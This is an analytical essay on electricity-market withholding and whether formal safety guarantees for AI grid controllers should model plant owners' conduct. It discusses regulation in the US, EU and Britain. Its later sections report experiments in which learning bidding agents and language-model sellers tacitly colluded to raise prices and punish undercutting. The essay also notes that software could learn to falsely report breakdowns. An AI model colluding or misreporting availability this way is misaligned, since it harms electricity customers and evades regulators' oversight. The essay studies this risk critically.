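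Xu and Stiewe (2026), in *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*, tested the link between withholding and tight supply more directly. They measured how much more power Germany could have imported in each hour from 2022 to 2024. When this spare capacity was already low, losing another gigawatt raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15 percent. If a unit's probability of suspected withholding was 50 percent, this would raise it to about 53.5 percent.

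The effect was about as large at typical levels of import room, so Xu and Stiewe's results don't show a sudden jump in the tightest hours. It also appeared only when they used wind, sunshine and demand in neighbouring countries to isolate changes in import room that German owners hadn't caused. They acknowledge that false alarms may cluster in tight hours, for instance if they underestimated the costs of plants that run mainly at peak times. There is reasonably good evidence that withholding increases when supply is tight, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

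### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation for a world model that may be wrong. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 24 hourly steps and an ε of 0.001, the result is 0.999²⁴, or 97.6 percent.

The calculation may overstate the risk, because it counts every hour with a wrong model as a failure, although the power may well stay on. Clustered errors would make little difference here, because the probability of at least one error during the day can't exceed 24 × 0.001, so the chance of a day without errors is still at least 97.6 percent.

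But ε has to be an upper limit for every hour, including the worst, so an average isn't enough. Suppose that owners violate the model's assumptions in one hour out of a thousand, or about nine hours a year, and that these hours fall one on each of the nine tightest evenings. The calculation is then too pessimistic on most days, but on those nine days the model is certain to be wrong at some point, so the probability that it holds all day is zero instead of the calculated 97.6 percent. If a realistic limit for a tight evening is 20 percent per hour, the calculation guarantees a probability of only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, that the model holds for four hours.

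In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) similarly concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a system is safe. A grid model could predict available capacity very well for 51 weeks of the year and still be useless in the week of a heatwave.

Even a genuine limit of one in a thousand would be too weak for some guarantees. Suppose an engineer proves that the probability of a violation is at most one in a million per hour, but the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The real-world guarantee is then only about one in a thousand. Better proofs can't close that gap, so the engineer has to improve the model or include more of what owners might do.

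### What limits withholding

Owners withhold much less often than these incentives might suggest, partly because of forward contracts, in which they sell power in advance at a fixed price. If the owner of the four units has sold 1,000 of its 2,000 megawatts this way and idles one unit, only 500 megawatts benefit from a higher price, so the price has to exceed $60 instead of $53.33 to make idling worthwhile. If it has sold 1,500 megawatts in advance, no price is high enough. A company that has sold more than it produces benefits from low prices, and may run plants at a loss to push prices down.

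However, forward contracts may protect the grid least when supply is tight, which is when it most needs protection. Xu and colleagues explain that companies usually sell a constant amount under these contracts for a month or year, while their output changes from hour to hour. If a company's plants produce more than usual on a tight evening, it has more electricity exposed to the market price than its monthly average suggests.

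Rivals also limit withholding. If rivals had two more units available at $51, idling one of the four would raise the price by only a dollar and lose the owner money. But rivals can't limit it when their plants have broken down or the transmission lines from those plants are full.

A price cap limits how much an owner can gain. With a cap of $53, idling one of the four units would never be profitable, but neither would running the plants that cost $55 and $70. Caps on hourly prices therefore have to be high enough to cover the costs of expensive plants, and a cap doesn't create supply by itself. PJM also runs auctions in which owners receive payments for having capacity available. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that the price in these auctions hit its cap in July 2026 while the shortfall in reserves grew.

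Such payments can also discourage withholding, because an owner who offers less capacity may lose them. In the model from *Incentivizing Investment and Reliability* (2023), they reduce withholding if the owner would lose more in capacity payments than it would gain from higher energy prices.

Fines work in a similar way but depend on detection. If an owner gains $15,000 an hour by idling a unit and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $150,000 for each hour to make withholding unprofitable. In Germany, the link between profit and idle plants was weaker in 2022 than in the other years. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because authorities were watching closely during the gas crisis. Scrutiny probably helps, though one unusual year isn't strong evidence. Xu and colleagues also cite InterGen, which falsely declared capacity unavailable in Britain during peak winter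 hours in 2016 and profited from the apparent shortage.

These limits are good reasons not to assume that every owner will idle every profitable unit, but some owners may still idle some of them.

### False guarantees and irrelevant ones

Suppose a developer tells the public, "The probability of a shortfall is at most 1.15 percent." If the owner idles a unit, the probability is 7.1 percent and the statement is false. A more careful developer might say, "If units break down independently 5 percent of the time and no owner holds one back, the probability of a shortfall is at most 1.15 percent." This statement is still true when the owner idles a unit, but it no longer puts any limit on the risk.

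Both developers can rely on the same proof, which has no error. The first developer's mistake was to leave out the condition. An engineer could fairly object that every guarantee has conditions. A bridge with a 40-tonne limit isn't badly designed just because it might collapse under a 60-tonne lorry. Dalrymple and colleagues regard explicit assumptions as an advantage of their approach, because regulators and the public can challenge those assumptions.

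I think this objection succeeds as a defence of the proof, but not as a defence of the choice of condition.

Owners have more reason to withhold power when the grid is short of it, whereas a lorry's weight doesn't depend on how weak the bridge is. If a developer knows that the guarantee's condition is most likely to fail when power is scarcest, describing that condition accurately is honest but doesn't give customers the protection they need at those times.

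How much this matters depends on who uses the guarantee. An operator who sees in the morning that only nine units are on offer can recalculate the risk as 7.1 percent and look for more power without knowing why the tenth is missing. But the reason matters for predicting what happens next. If two units have broken down and the owner of four others could gain more than a million dollars an hour by idling one, past breakdown rates are a poor guide to whether the remaining eight will keep running.

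Planners have a harder problem, because they decide years in advance whether ten units are enough. If they rely on the 1.15 percent figure, they may not build or contract for an eleventh, and by the time an owner idles a unit, it is too late to build another.

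## What is the case for certifying physical limits alone?

An engineer can accept that plant owners sometimes withhold output for profit and still think the certificate should not cover their conduct. On this view, the people who certify a controller should prove that it keeps frequency, voltage and line flows in range, and a regulator with different skills and legal powers should deal with manipulation by the owners.

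### Separation of concerns

Computer scientists call this kind of division a separation of concerns, a phrase they trace to Edsger Dijkstra's *On the role of scientific thought* (1974). Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming, observed that a program must be correct, should be efficient, and may or may not be worth having. He advised programmers to study these questions one at a time, because tackling them together makes each harder.

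The essay applies the same idea to specifications. Someone has to state which properties a system needs, and someone else has to build it with those properties. Without an agreed statement, nobody can tell whether a disappointing system has a fault or whether its builders correctly made the wrong thing. An engineer who certifies a controller against three physical limits has a well-defined job and can finish it.

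Dijkstra also thought that a field works best behind a "thin interface", so that the people in it need little detailed knowledge of other fields. The interface between grid control and the market could be very thin. To keep the grid within its physical limits, a controller needs little more from the market than the megawatts available from each plant. It doesn't need information about contracts, fuel costs or motives.

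But Dijkstra thought one could concentrate on one concern without ignoring the rest. The engineer's proof can show that the controller keeps three limits, but it can't show that those limits are what customers need. His division of labour leaves that as a separate job.

### Physics is more stable than trading

The equations for power flow are the same in Texas and Scotland, and will be the same in twenty years. Engineers can test a generator and compare the result with their model. Traders, however, change what they do when the rules change, and they can read a controller's published model and trade against it.

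ARIA's criteria for early applications call for settled science and phenomena that people can measure in enough detail. Trading does badly on both, because economists never settled their argument about California and meters don't record why a company left a plant idle.

Britain has a recent example of conduct that continued despite a rule against it. A large gas plant that switches off may have to stay off for around six hours, according to the *Market Monitoring 12 Month Review 2022* (2022) by ESO, as NESO was then called. A plant that stops at 1 p.m. therefore can't return until around 7 p.m., when the evening peak is ending. In the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23, some owners announced at short notice that such a plant would stop. According to Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), the operator often had to pay a very high price to keep it running.

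In October 2023 Ofgem banned power plant owners from making an excessive profit after withdrawing a plant during the day of delivery, which starts at 5 a.m. On January 8, 2025, a cold day with little wind, two gas plants were due to stop at around 1 p.m. Their owners had said so before the delivery day began, so the ban did not apply. The grid operator paid the owners between £2,900 and £5,750 per megawatt-hour to keep the plants running.

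An engineer who had modelled only last-minute withdrawals would have missed the earlier ones. It is less clear that owners switched to earlier withdrawals after the ban, since Ofgem found no clear trend in that direction.

A cruder world model, in which any plant may be unavailable in the evening with or without notice, would have covered both cases. In each, the plant was going to be off during the evening peak unless the operator paid. The ban affected how much notice the operator received and what the owner could charge. The cruder model would not need revising each time Ofgem rewrote a licence condition.

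The rules on physical limits also change more than the underlying physics does. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes how American reliability standards moved over twenty years from rigid "bright-line" rules to more flexible, risk-based ones.

ARIA wrote its criteria to choose a first demonstration, not to decide what a model of the grid may omit. Its thesis also lists infectious disease and complex business processes as possible applications, and mentions a lockdown that changes electricity demand. The modelling languages that ARIA wanted to unify include open games, which describe strategic players in parts that modellers can join together.

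Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow one system to combine a rigorous model of its engineering with a weaker model of the people around it. Their self-driving car example includes models of human preferences and objectives, and their example of translating software between programming languages covers what an attacker can and cannot do.

### A broken unit and a withheld one

The controller also can't detect manipulation from the state of the grid. Frequency, voltages, line flows and plant output can be the same whether a plant is offline because a pipe burst or because a trader chose to withhold it, so a specification that refers only to these quantities can't rule out one case without ruling out the other.

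People with far more information than a controller also struggle to tell the difference. In the year to August 2022, ESO's software produced about 60,000 alerts about possible breaches of market rules. The monitoring staff investigated 1,748 cases and raised 177 of them with Ofgem. Although they could sample recorded calls and messages, they sometimes had to ask the owner, who then gave a reasonable technical explanation.

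Even whether a plant counts as "unavailable" is partly a commercial matter. On January 8, 2025, a third British gas plant began the day on a planned outage, but the outage ended early and the plant ran from 1:30 p.m. until 8:10 p.m. at £600 per megawatt-hour.

This is a convincing argument against asking a controller to detect manipulation, but not against using a model in which the unit may be missing for any reason, because that model doesn't require anyone to determine why the unit is missing.

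Specifications can also cover more than the state of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues allow them to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A specification could therefore cover whether a unit would have run if the controller had paid less for late power, although a verifier would need a model of the owner to check this. ARIA's best-known example of a specification makes this kind of comparison, so anyone who relies on that example can't also insist that specifications describe only the state of the grid.

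### Harm that would have happened anyway

That example is the specification that counts harm against an AI system only if the person would have been unharmed had the system done nothing. For a grid, one could write it as:

P(a customer loses power with the controller, but would not have lost it without the controller) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small probability that the public has accepted. ARIA added that, during the programme, specifications should focus particularly on harm "from within the system itself". If an owner withholds a power plant and a town would have lost power under any controller, the blackout does not count as harm of this kind.

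There is a good moral argument for certifying physical limits alone. The developer of a controller can't command the owners, so it seems unfair to hold the developer responsible for what they do. Doing so might even help the owners shift blame, because after a blackout they could claim that a certified controller should have coped.

However, the result depends on what "without the controller" means. If it means that nobody sends any instructions to the power plants, the grid would soon collapse, and almost every customer would have lost power anyway. The controller could then cause many blackouts and still pass. The comparison is useful only if the controller is compared with a realistic alternative, such as the existing operators and their software.

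It also depends on how the model represents the owner. The town in the earlier example can safely import 600 of the 1,000 megawatts it needs and gets the rest from a local plant. Suppose the existing operators buy the plant's 400 megawatts a day ahead for $60 per megawatt-hour. The new controller also tries to buy a day ahead, but if power is still missing in the last hour, it pays up to $1,000 per megawatt-hour. The plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, so by waiting, its owner can raise the hourly profit from 400 × $20 = $8,000 to 400 × $960 = $384,000. When the owner waits, the plant fails to start in time on one evening in twenty, and customers who need 400 megawatts lose power.

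| How the model describes the owner | What happens with the existing operators | What happens with the controller | Does the harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner always waits until the last hour | The plant is missing or late | The plant is late | No, if the same customers would have lost power anyway |
| The owner sells wherever the profit is higher | The owner sells a day ahead | The owner waits, and the plant sometimes fails to start | Yes, on about 5 percent of evenings |

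Both rows use the same specification. In the first, the modeller fixes the owner's action before making the comparison, so the controller appears to have no influence on it. In the second, the modeller instead fixes how the owner chooses, so the controller's generous payments become part of the cause of the action.

A dispatch rule that makes withholding profitable is also "within the system", even though the owner who responds to the rule is outside it. In the United States, *18 CFR § 35.28* (2020) counts "inappropriate dispatch" as a market violation if it raises substantial concerns about unnecessary inefficiency.

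The responsibility argument therefore holds if the owner would have withheld the plant under any controller, but not if the controller gave the owner the reason to withhold it. Either way, blaming the owner does not settle what engineers should prepare for, just as making arson a crime does not stop building codes from requiring fire exits.

### Impartiality and commercial data

A system operator has to treat competing companies alike. When FERC drew up its rules for regional operators, it proposed that an operator and its employees have no financial interest in any market participant, and that no participant control the operator's decisions. A controller that treated a particular company as untrustworthy might buy less of its power. The company would lose money without a hearing, and its rivals would gain.

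The operator may also lack the evidence to judge whether a company is manipulating the market. In Britain's balancing market, the operator dispatches plants using the prices, expected output and technical limits they submit (ESO, 2022). A regulator who suspects a company of withholding supply would also want to know its fuel costs, how much power it had already sold, and what its traders said to one another.

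Several rules separate the people who run a grid from those who watch its market. FERC's Order No. 719 (2008) removed market monitors from the direct supervision of grid operators' managers. The tariff of New York's operator, NYISO, bars the monitor from administering the tariff, except for the monitor's own listed duties. In Britain, the monitors work for the operator but in a ringfenced team, according to NESO's *Market Monitoring*.

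These rules separate staff and decisions, but they don't keep commercial information away from the operator. Order No. 719 also requires operators to give monitors access to data, and FERC's *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis Through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012) requires operators to send data to the regulator. New York's monitor may supply the inputs that the operator uses for "mitigation", which means correcting offers that reflect market power. A judgement about a company's conduct can therefore affect dispatch without the operator having to make that judgement alone.

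The law also requires some operators to look for manipulation. NESO's licence requires it to monitor the balancing markets for rule breaches, and its team reports its findings to Ofgem. In the European Union, anyone who professionally arranges energy trades must report a suspected breach within four weeks, according to Better Regulation's *Article 15 Obligations of persons professionally arranging or executing transactions* (2024). The 2024 revision of the law broadened these duties, according to the EU's agency for energy regulators, ACER (2025).

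ESO also justified its ringfence by noting that the operator buys services in these markets, so the team has to scrutinise the operator's own actions as well as the companies'. A controller that took over the buying would need the same scrutiny.

Impartiality is a good reason not to let a controller decide who is cheating, but it doesn't justify assuming that all owners will supply as much power as they can. A model that accounts for the possibility of any owner holding back plants would require more backup against large companies than small ones, but engineers already do the same for equipment failures when they hold reserve against the loss of the largest unit.

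### Auditing and sharing a short specification

The three physical limits fit on half a page, and an auditor can understand all of them. A proof is only as good as the human check of the specification and models it relies on. ARIA requires teams of people to audit the mathematical models behind its certificates, and every clause about trading would give them more to check and dispute.

A short physical specification could also work in many countries. ARIA hoped its tools would eventually let different actors verify certificates from one another's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. Those actors could probably agree on what an overloaded line is, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on what manipulation is, which American law defines differently from British and EU law.

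Reliability standards already cross borders. The Federal Power Act's reliability section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, requires the American standards body to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico. The body's standards apply both in states with competitive power auctions and in states where one utility owns most of the plants.

However, a short specification may rest on a long list of assumptions that an auditor also has to check. Suppose a developer proves a controller safe in a country with fifty small power companies, then sells it in one where a single company owns 40 percent of the capacity. The proof is still correct, but its assumption that enough plants will be available is much less plausible. A local auditor would have to examine who owns the plants, which is the sort of question the short specification was supposed to avoid.

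A clause about availability can also be short. For example, "Keep the limits even if the largest owner withdraws 1,000 megawatts" doesn't require a definition of manipulation, and engineers could use it in another country by changing the number.

Physical limits can also affect competition. In the town with two lines, the local plant's owner is a pivotal supplier only because a sensible safety rule requires each line to be able to carry all the imports alone. Under the U.S. Code, FERC must give due weight to the standards body's technical expertise, but it may not defer to that body on how a standard would affect competition.

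Physical audits can also run late. Britain's grid operator did not have to produce its 2026 report on frequency risk because the previous assessment and its approval had taken so long, according to Energy Live News' *NESO misses key grid-risk reports as scrutiny of operator deepens*.

### Who answers for the assumptions

Separating two concerns works only if someone has decided what each side may expect of the other. In a 1976 talk, Dijkstra illustrated this with the IBM 650, an early computer on which a certain short program blew a fuse. The manual didn't mention the fault, but programmers at one organisation discovered it and triggered it on purpose, because they received extra machine time when the computer broke down.

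The maintenance engineer could say that programmers knew about the fault and should avoid it, and the programmers could reply that nothing in the manual forbade the program. Neither side could prove the other wrong until someone decided whether the machine had to survive that program.

The same argument could follow a blackout on a grid with a purely physical certificate. The developer would say that the controller stayed within its limits and that the proof assumed enough plants would be running. The owner of an idle plant would say no law required it to run, and the regulator might agree. South Australia came close to this in 2017, when customers lost power while a turbine stood idle because its owner thought running it would be unprofitable.

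Dijkstra proposed a stricter test for systems made of parts. A part that receives a message should check whether it is valid, and should neither treat an invalid message as valid nor break because of one. If these precautions require too many resources, he wrote, the designer should treat the sender and receiver as one part.

On a grid, one such message is an owner's declaration that 400 megawatts will be available this evening. The controller can't fully check it in advance. If the declaration is false but the controller has other power ready, engineers can still specify the controller and the market separately. If the false declaration leaves the town without power, the two are one part by Dijkstra's test, and engineers have to specify them together.

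Dijkstra preferred repairing the IBM 650 to asking programmers to avoid its fault, because there were far fewer machines than programs. The same reasoning favours making the controller cope with missing power plants, because a grid would have one controller and perhaps dozens of companies whose trading keeps changing.

The alternative is to make someone else responsible for ensuring that the assumption holds. American law does this for one kind of conflict. If a reliability standard conflicts with a market rule that FERC has approved, the U.S. Code requires the operator to keep following the market rule until FERC finds a conflict and a change to the rule takes effect. But the same section does not let FERC or the standards body set adequacy standards, and it preserves the states' authority over adequacy. An engineer who assumes that enough plants will be available in an American state therefore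 needs to find out who in that state has a duty to ensure this, and whether they can get a missing plant running before the evening peak.

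## Can regulators deal with market abuse in time?

A developer who certifies only physical limits relies on someone else to keep enough power plants available. A regulator can do this by punishing owners who withhold power, or by requiring them in advance to offer every working plant to the market. Punishment usually takes years, while an advance requirement can help on the day the plants are needed. The American ban on market manipulation works only through punishment.

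### How American law divides the task

On August 8, 2005, Congress enacted both section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which makes reliability standards mandatory, and section 222, which bans market manipulation. FERC oversees reliability, while NERC, an independent non-profit, and several regional bodies develop and implement the standards, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. Under the U.S. Code, NERC and the regional bodies are not federal agencies. FERC itself enforces the ban on market manipulation.

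An owner who openly withholds power for profit, such as by keeping a plant shut, does not necessarily violate either section. Reliability standards are requirements for the "reliable operation" of the high-voltage grid, and section 222 prohibits only a "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance".

Section 221 of the same Act also bans knowingly giving a federal agency false information about wholesale prices or the availability of transmission capacity, with intent to distort the agency's data. The ban doesn't cover a plant owner who tells a grid operator that a working turbine is broken, because that report concerns neither subject and most American grid operators aren't federal agencies. Section 222 gives private parties, including customers who lose power, no right to sue.

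In November 2001, FERC proposed a much wider rule, under which every company allowed to sell at market prices would have to accept a ban on "anticompetitive behavior" and the "exercise of market power". That would have covered withholding without any deception. FERC instead adopted six Market Behavior Rules in 2003. In 2006, after Congress had passed the new ban on manipulation, FERC dropped its own manipulation rule and kept four of the others (FERC, *Investigation of Terms and Conditions of Public Utility Market-Based Rate Authorizations*, 2006).

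Two of the surviving rules are more useful against withholding than the ban. One requires owners to run plants, declare outages and submit bids according to their local market's approved rules. The other forbids sellers from giving grid operators false or misleading information, unless they took due care to avoid doing so. FERC can therefore act on an invented breakdown without proving that the owner meant to defraud anyone.

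### What FERC must prove about intent

To punish manipulation under section 222, FERC has to prove more. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006), the rule that put the ban into effect, sets out three elements:

- The company used a fraudulent scheme, made a material misstatement, or left out a material fact that it had a duty to disclose.
- It did so with "scienter", the legal term for a guilty state of mind.
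- The conduct was connected with a sale or transmission of power that FERC regulates.

FERC defines fraud broadly, as any action taken for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market. FERC doesn't have to show that the conduct fooled anyone or cost anyone money. Recklessness is enough to establish scienter, the state of mind required for a violation, but negligence and bad management are not. One industry association wanted FERC to require "extreme recklessness", but FERC declined to write any specific standard into the rule.

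The Enron trader who asked for a false outage would easily meet this test, but the Californian plant that wrongly reported a breakdown on May 7, 2001 might not if its trading office was merely careless.

FERC also presumes that conduct is not fraudulent if it follows an operator's approved market rules. That is fair to companies, which need to know what they may do. But the ban is of little use when the market rules themselves are the problem, as they were when California exported power during the shortage of August 2020.

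### Europe and Britain

European law depends less on intent. The main law is the Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT), which the European Union adopted in 2011. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under REMIT, a company manipulates the market if its trades or orders give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or hold the price at an artificial level. A regulator has to show intent only when an attempt at manipulation failed.

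Motive still matters in practice, because a company accused of holding a price at an artificial level can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. An owner would probably say the plant was unprofitable or needed repairs, and the regulator would then have to argue about costs and breakdowns, as the economists did about California.

Under the EU's 2024 revision of REMIT, national law must allow fines of at least 15 percent of a company's annual turnover for serious breaches. By comparison, neither of Germany's fines for the false sales of 2019 exceeded €200,000.

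The revision also added duties for companies whose software decides when, at what price or in what quantity to trade, with little or no human involvement. They must tell their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency, that they trade this way. They must also keep records and have controls that prevent faulty orders and stop the software from breaking REMIT's rules. The regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategy. These duties apply before anybody suspects abuse, but they don't require a company to prove that its software will compete. They also don't apply to Great Britain, which had left the EU by then.

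Britain relies partly on conditions in the licences that large generators need to operate. One condition bars a generator from making an excessive profit when a transmission line is full and the operator has to pay it to change its output. Another is the 2023 ban on excessive profits by owners who withdraw plants at short notice. Ofgem doesn't have to prove deception under either condition, so they are easier to apply than a ban on fraud. But they cover only the conduct Ofgem had in mind when it wrote them, so the 2023 condition did not apply to the two gas plants that the operator paid to keep running in January 2025.

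### How long the remedies took

California's crisis shows roughly how fast a regulator can move under great pressure. Wholesale prices began to climb in May 2000. FERC responded with four orders that Sweeney treats as the main federal interventions, issued on November 1 and December 15, 2000, and April 26 and June 19, 2001.

The December order set a "soft" limit of $150 per megawatt-hour, which sellers could exceed if they reported and justified their costs. Prices stayed far above it. The April order, which took effect on May 29, required generators to offer all the power their plants could produce and limited prices whenever California's reserves ran low. The June order extended the price limits to every hour and to the other western states.

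The duty to offer therefore took effect a year after prices first rose, and three weeks after the last rolling blackout.

Other cases took longer:

| Conduct | When it began | What the regulator did | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected withholding in California | May 2000 | FERC's duty to offer, in force from May 2001 | 1 year |
| Late withdrawals of British gas plants | Winter 2021–22 | Ofgem's licence condition, October 2023 | 2 years |
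| Sales of non-existent power in Germany | June 2019 | Fines, 2021 | 2 years |
| InterGen's false declarations in Britain | Winter 2016 | £37 million penalty, April 2020 | 3 to 4 years |
| Barclays' trading in and around California | November 2006 | FERC's penalty order, July 2013 | 6 years 8 months |

The Barclays case shows how long an accused company can contest a penalty. According to FERC (2013), the bank manipulated electricity markets from November 2006 to December 2008. In 2012, when the earliest trades were more than five years old, FERC ordered the bank to answer the accusation. Barclays then used its right under the Federal Power Act to have FERC set a penalty without a formal hearing and seek to enforce it in a federal court. FERC set the penalty at $435 million. The two sides settled in 2017 for $105 million, including repaid profits.

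Refunds from California's crisis took even longer. In 2013 Powerex, the trading arm of a Canadian utility, agreed to a settlement worth $750 million over its sales during the crisis, while denying wrongdoing. Late refunds are much better than none, but they can't undo the blackouts customers went through in 2001.

Delay also weakens deterrence. If a company can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a fine due in nine years costs it about half as much as the same fine due today (1.08⁹ ≈ 2). Regulators can correct for this by adding interest, but they can't do much about a trader who made the decision and left the company years before the fine arrived.

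### Did the federal orders end California's crisis?

Spot prices fell from several hundred dollars per megawatt-hour in the spring of 2001 to well below $100 by the end of the summer. That fall does not by itself show that FERC's orders worked and merely came too late.

The orders probably helped. The June order limited what an owner could gain by idling a plant. It also removed a reason for sellers to hold back power today in expectation of a higher price tomorrow.

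But prices had already started to fall before the June order, and several other things changed at about the same time. Natural gas became much cheaper, some new plants opened, and Californians cut their peak demand by roughly a tenth. The state had also signed long-term contracts for a large part of its power, which would have weakened the incentive to withhold power even if FERC had done nothing. As with the end of the blackouts, we can't tell from the timing alone how much the orders achieved.

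The contracts were also a result of the delay. CPUC complained that the blackouts had forced officials to sign them at "exorbitant prices", and Sweeney describes the resulting debts as a lasting burden on the state. Faster federal action might have strengthened the state's bargaining position.

FERC could limit prices and require plants to offer their power without first finding out who had withheld it. Its orders changed the rules for every generator at once, while its inquiries into particular plants were still going on years later. If regulators can act quickly at all, it will probably be through market-wide rules like these.

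### Duties that apply in advance

A duty to offer power fits a physical-only specification better than a ban on fraud does. The engineer's proof depends on a certain amount of capacity being available this evening. A duty to offer requires a particular owner to supply that capacity, while a ban on manipulation only makes withholding it less attractive. In the town that needs 400 megawatts from its local plant, the plant's owner would become responsible for making that assumption hold.

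The duty to offer power is not enough by itself. The owner could comply by offering the 400 megawatts at an absurdly high price, which is why FERC also limited prices. The duty also gives a dishonest owner a reason to invent a breakdown instead of withholding power openly. An invented breakdown is easier to punish than open withholding but harder to detect.

California tried to close that gap with a 2002 state law. According to CPUC, the law allowed the authorities to monitor plants for unnecessary outages as they occurred, regulate planned shutdowns, review whether unplanned ones were legitimate, and penalise violations. This is closer to the speed a grid needs, but an inspector who finds at 4 p.m. that a steam unit is in good order still can't have it running by 5 p.m. if it has been cold for days.

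A duty to supply power also doesn't provide fuel, staff or working machinery. California had blackouts in January 2001 despite a federal order to supply the state. A duty that covers only working plants wouldn't have covered South Australia's idle turbine.

Regulators also change these duties. In July 2002 FERC raised California's price limit from about $92 to $250 per megawatt-hour. CPUC objected and asked FERC to keep requiring generators to bid in all their available power. A developer whose proof relied on the old price limit to keep withholding unprofitable would have had to recheck the proof that month, even though the grid had not changed.

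A legal duty can justify assuming that less capacity will be withheld, but not that none will be, unless the authorities can detect a breach and replace the missing power before the grid needs it.

### Bidding software that learns

All of these laws assume that a person decides what to bid. Companies increasingly leave that decision to software, and some of it learns from experience.

In a 2020 experiment outside electricity, Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs learned to charge consistently more than competition would allow, although they had no instructions to do so and could not communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether it could happen on a power grid.

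The simulation used a network with seven connection points and four generators, each controlled by its own learning agent. In every round, the agents submitted offers and the market chose the cheapest dispatch that the lines could carry. Each agent then saw its own output and profit and the price at every point, but not the other agents' offers.

An agent's offer started at its generator's true running cost and rose in a straight line as output increased. The agent chose only how steeply the offer rose, up to a limit that matched a price cap of €4,000 per megawatt-hour. Its goal was to earn as much as possible over time, and it was never told to collude.

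Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran 18 versions of this market, combining three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and either real line limits or lines so large that they never filled. Each version lasted 100,000 rounds. When the lines had limits, prices rose much further above the competitive level, and they rose furthest when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar.

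The generators' sizes help to explain this. The four generators could together produce 157 megawatts, while demand never exceeded 96. Without the largest, the other three could still supply 115. So no agent was a pivotal supplier as long as power could flow freely, and the agents had power over prices mainly where full transmission lines kept out their rivals' power.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a generator behind a congested transmission line can charge more without colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three of the 18 markets for further tests because they were fairly stable and an agent could have earned more in the short run by undercutting the others.

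They first forced one agent to undercut the others. In both low-demand markets, its rivals responded by cutting their own offers, which made undercutting less profitable, and then gradually raised them again. Cartels punish members who undercut them in the same way. In one of these two markets, one rival hardly took part in the punishment. In the third market, where demand was higher, there was no clear punishment.

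Next they retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no concern for future profits. The punishment disappeared from the two low-demand markets, as expected if it had been part of a long-term strategy. But the offers did not generally become more competitive. Much of the high price must therefore have come from the full lines, not from collusion.

Finally, the agents took turns choosing whatever offer was best for them at that moment. In the low-demand markets, the first agent to change its offer usually gained, but profits then generally fell below their earlier level. The two low-demand markets therefore passed all three tests for tacit collusion. The third market passed none, although its prices were also above the competitive level.

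The result is a serious warning, but it is easy to overstate. The researchers tested only three of the 18 markets, which they chose for being informative, so finding collusion in two does not show how often it happens. They also adapted the grid from earlier work that had designed it so that strong collusion could arise. Demand and costs never changed, which makes rivals' behavior easier to learn than in a real market.

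The agents acted separately, but during training the software that scored their choices could use information from across the market that competing companies wouldn't normally share. An experiment in which each company trained its agent alone would be more convincing.

The experiment also concerns prices, not blackouts. Every agent offered all its capacity and could only raise its asking price, which is economic withholding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou didn't let the agents declare a plant unavailable. If a company gave its software that option, the software could learn whether falsely reporting breakdowns is profitable.

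Language models behave somewhat differently, because people can talk to them and they can talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market with five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Using different models for different sellers did not always reduce collusion. Regulatory oversight reduced it, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and reach higher levels. The simulation was short and did not model an electricity market, but it is common for a company to tell its trading software to earn more.

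### What happens to rules based on intent

If the four generators in the simulation belonged to four real American companies, FERC would have trouble proving manipulation, because no trader planned to keep prices high. The companies had only told their software to make money, which is lawful.

FERC might argue that a company was reckless if it knew that such software could learn to collude and used it anyway. That argument will become easier to make as more experiments appear, and it will be easiest to make against a company whose own tests had revealed the problem. A company that ran no tests could say it was only careless, which the ban doesn't cover. A rule based on intent can therefore give companies a reason not to test their software.

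FERC's earlier manipulation rule, which it repealed in 2006, might have worked better here. It included a test of whether the effect on the market was foreseeable, and several companies asked FERC to require proof of a guilty state of mind instead. Foreseeability would be a sensible standard for software, since one can ask what a program was likely to do without deciding what it intended.

Even proof of recklessness wouldn't settle the case, because the agents deceived nobody. They made offers that anyone could accept, at prices the market rules allowed. European and British regulators are in a better position because they can act against an artificial price without proving intent. They would still have to show that the price was artificial and didn't simply reflect a full transmission line.

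This would be hard to show from market data alone. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could force an agent to undercut its rivals, erase its memory and run the market again. A regulator can't do that to a working power market. To run the same test, it would need copies of the companies' software and a good simulation of the grid, so the EU's power to ask for trading strategies is more valuable than it may sound.

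Learning software also makes slow penalties less effective. A human trader may worry about a fine that could arrive in seven years, but a fine affects a learning agent only if its owner includes one in the training, and even then distant losses have very little effect. The agents in the 2026 experiment discounted each future round to 99 percent of the one before. If a round lasted an hour, a fine due after 1,000 rounds, or about six weeks, would count for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its value, less than one ten-thousandth.

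Fines can still work, because a company that fears them can limit what its software agent may bid, or switch it off. But the company first has to understand what the agent is doing, and someone has to be watching when the agent's behavior changes.

Duties that apply in advance have fewer of these problems. A limit on offers applies equally to a program and a person, whether or not the program colluded. A company can also make its software comply with a duty to offer by removing the option to hold back a working plant. The case for such duties was already good when only people were bidding, and automated bidding makes it stronger.

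### Do AI rules for the energy sector cover market conduct?

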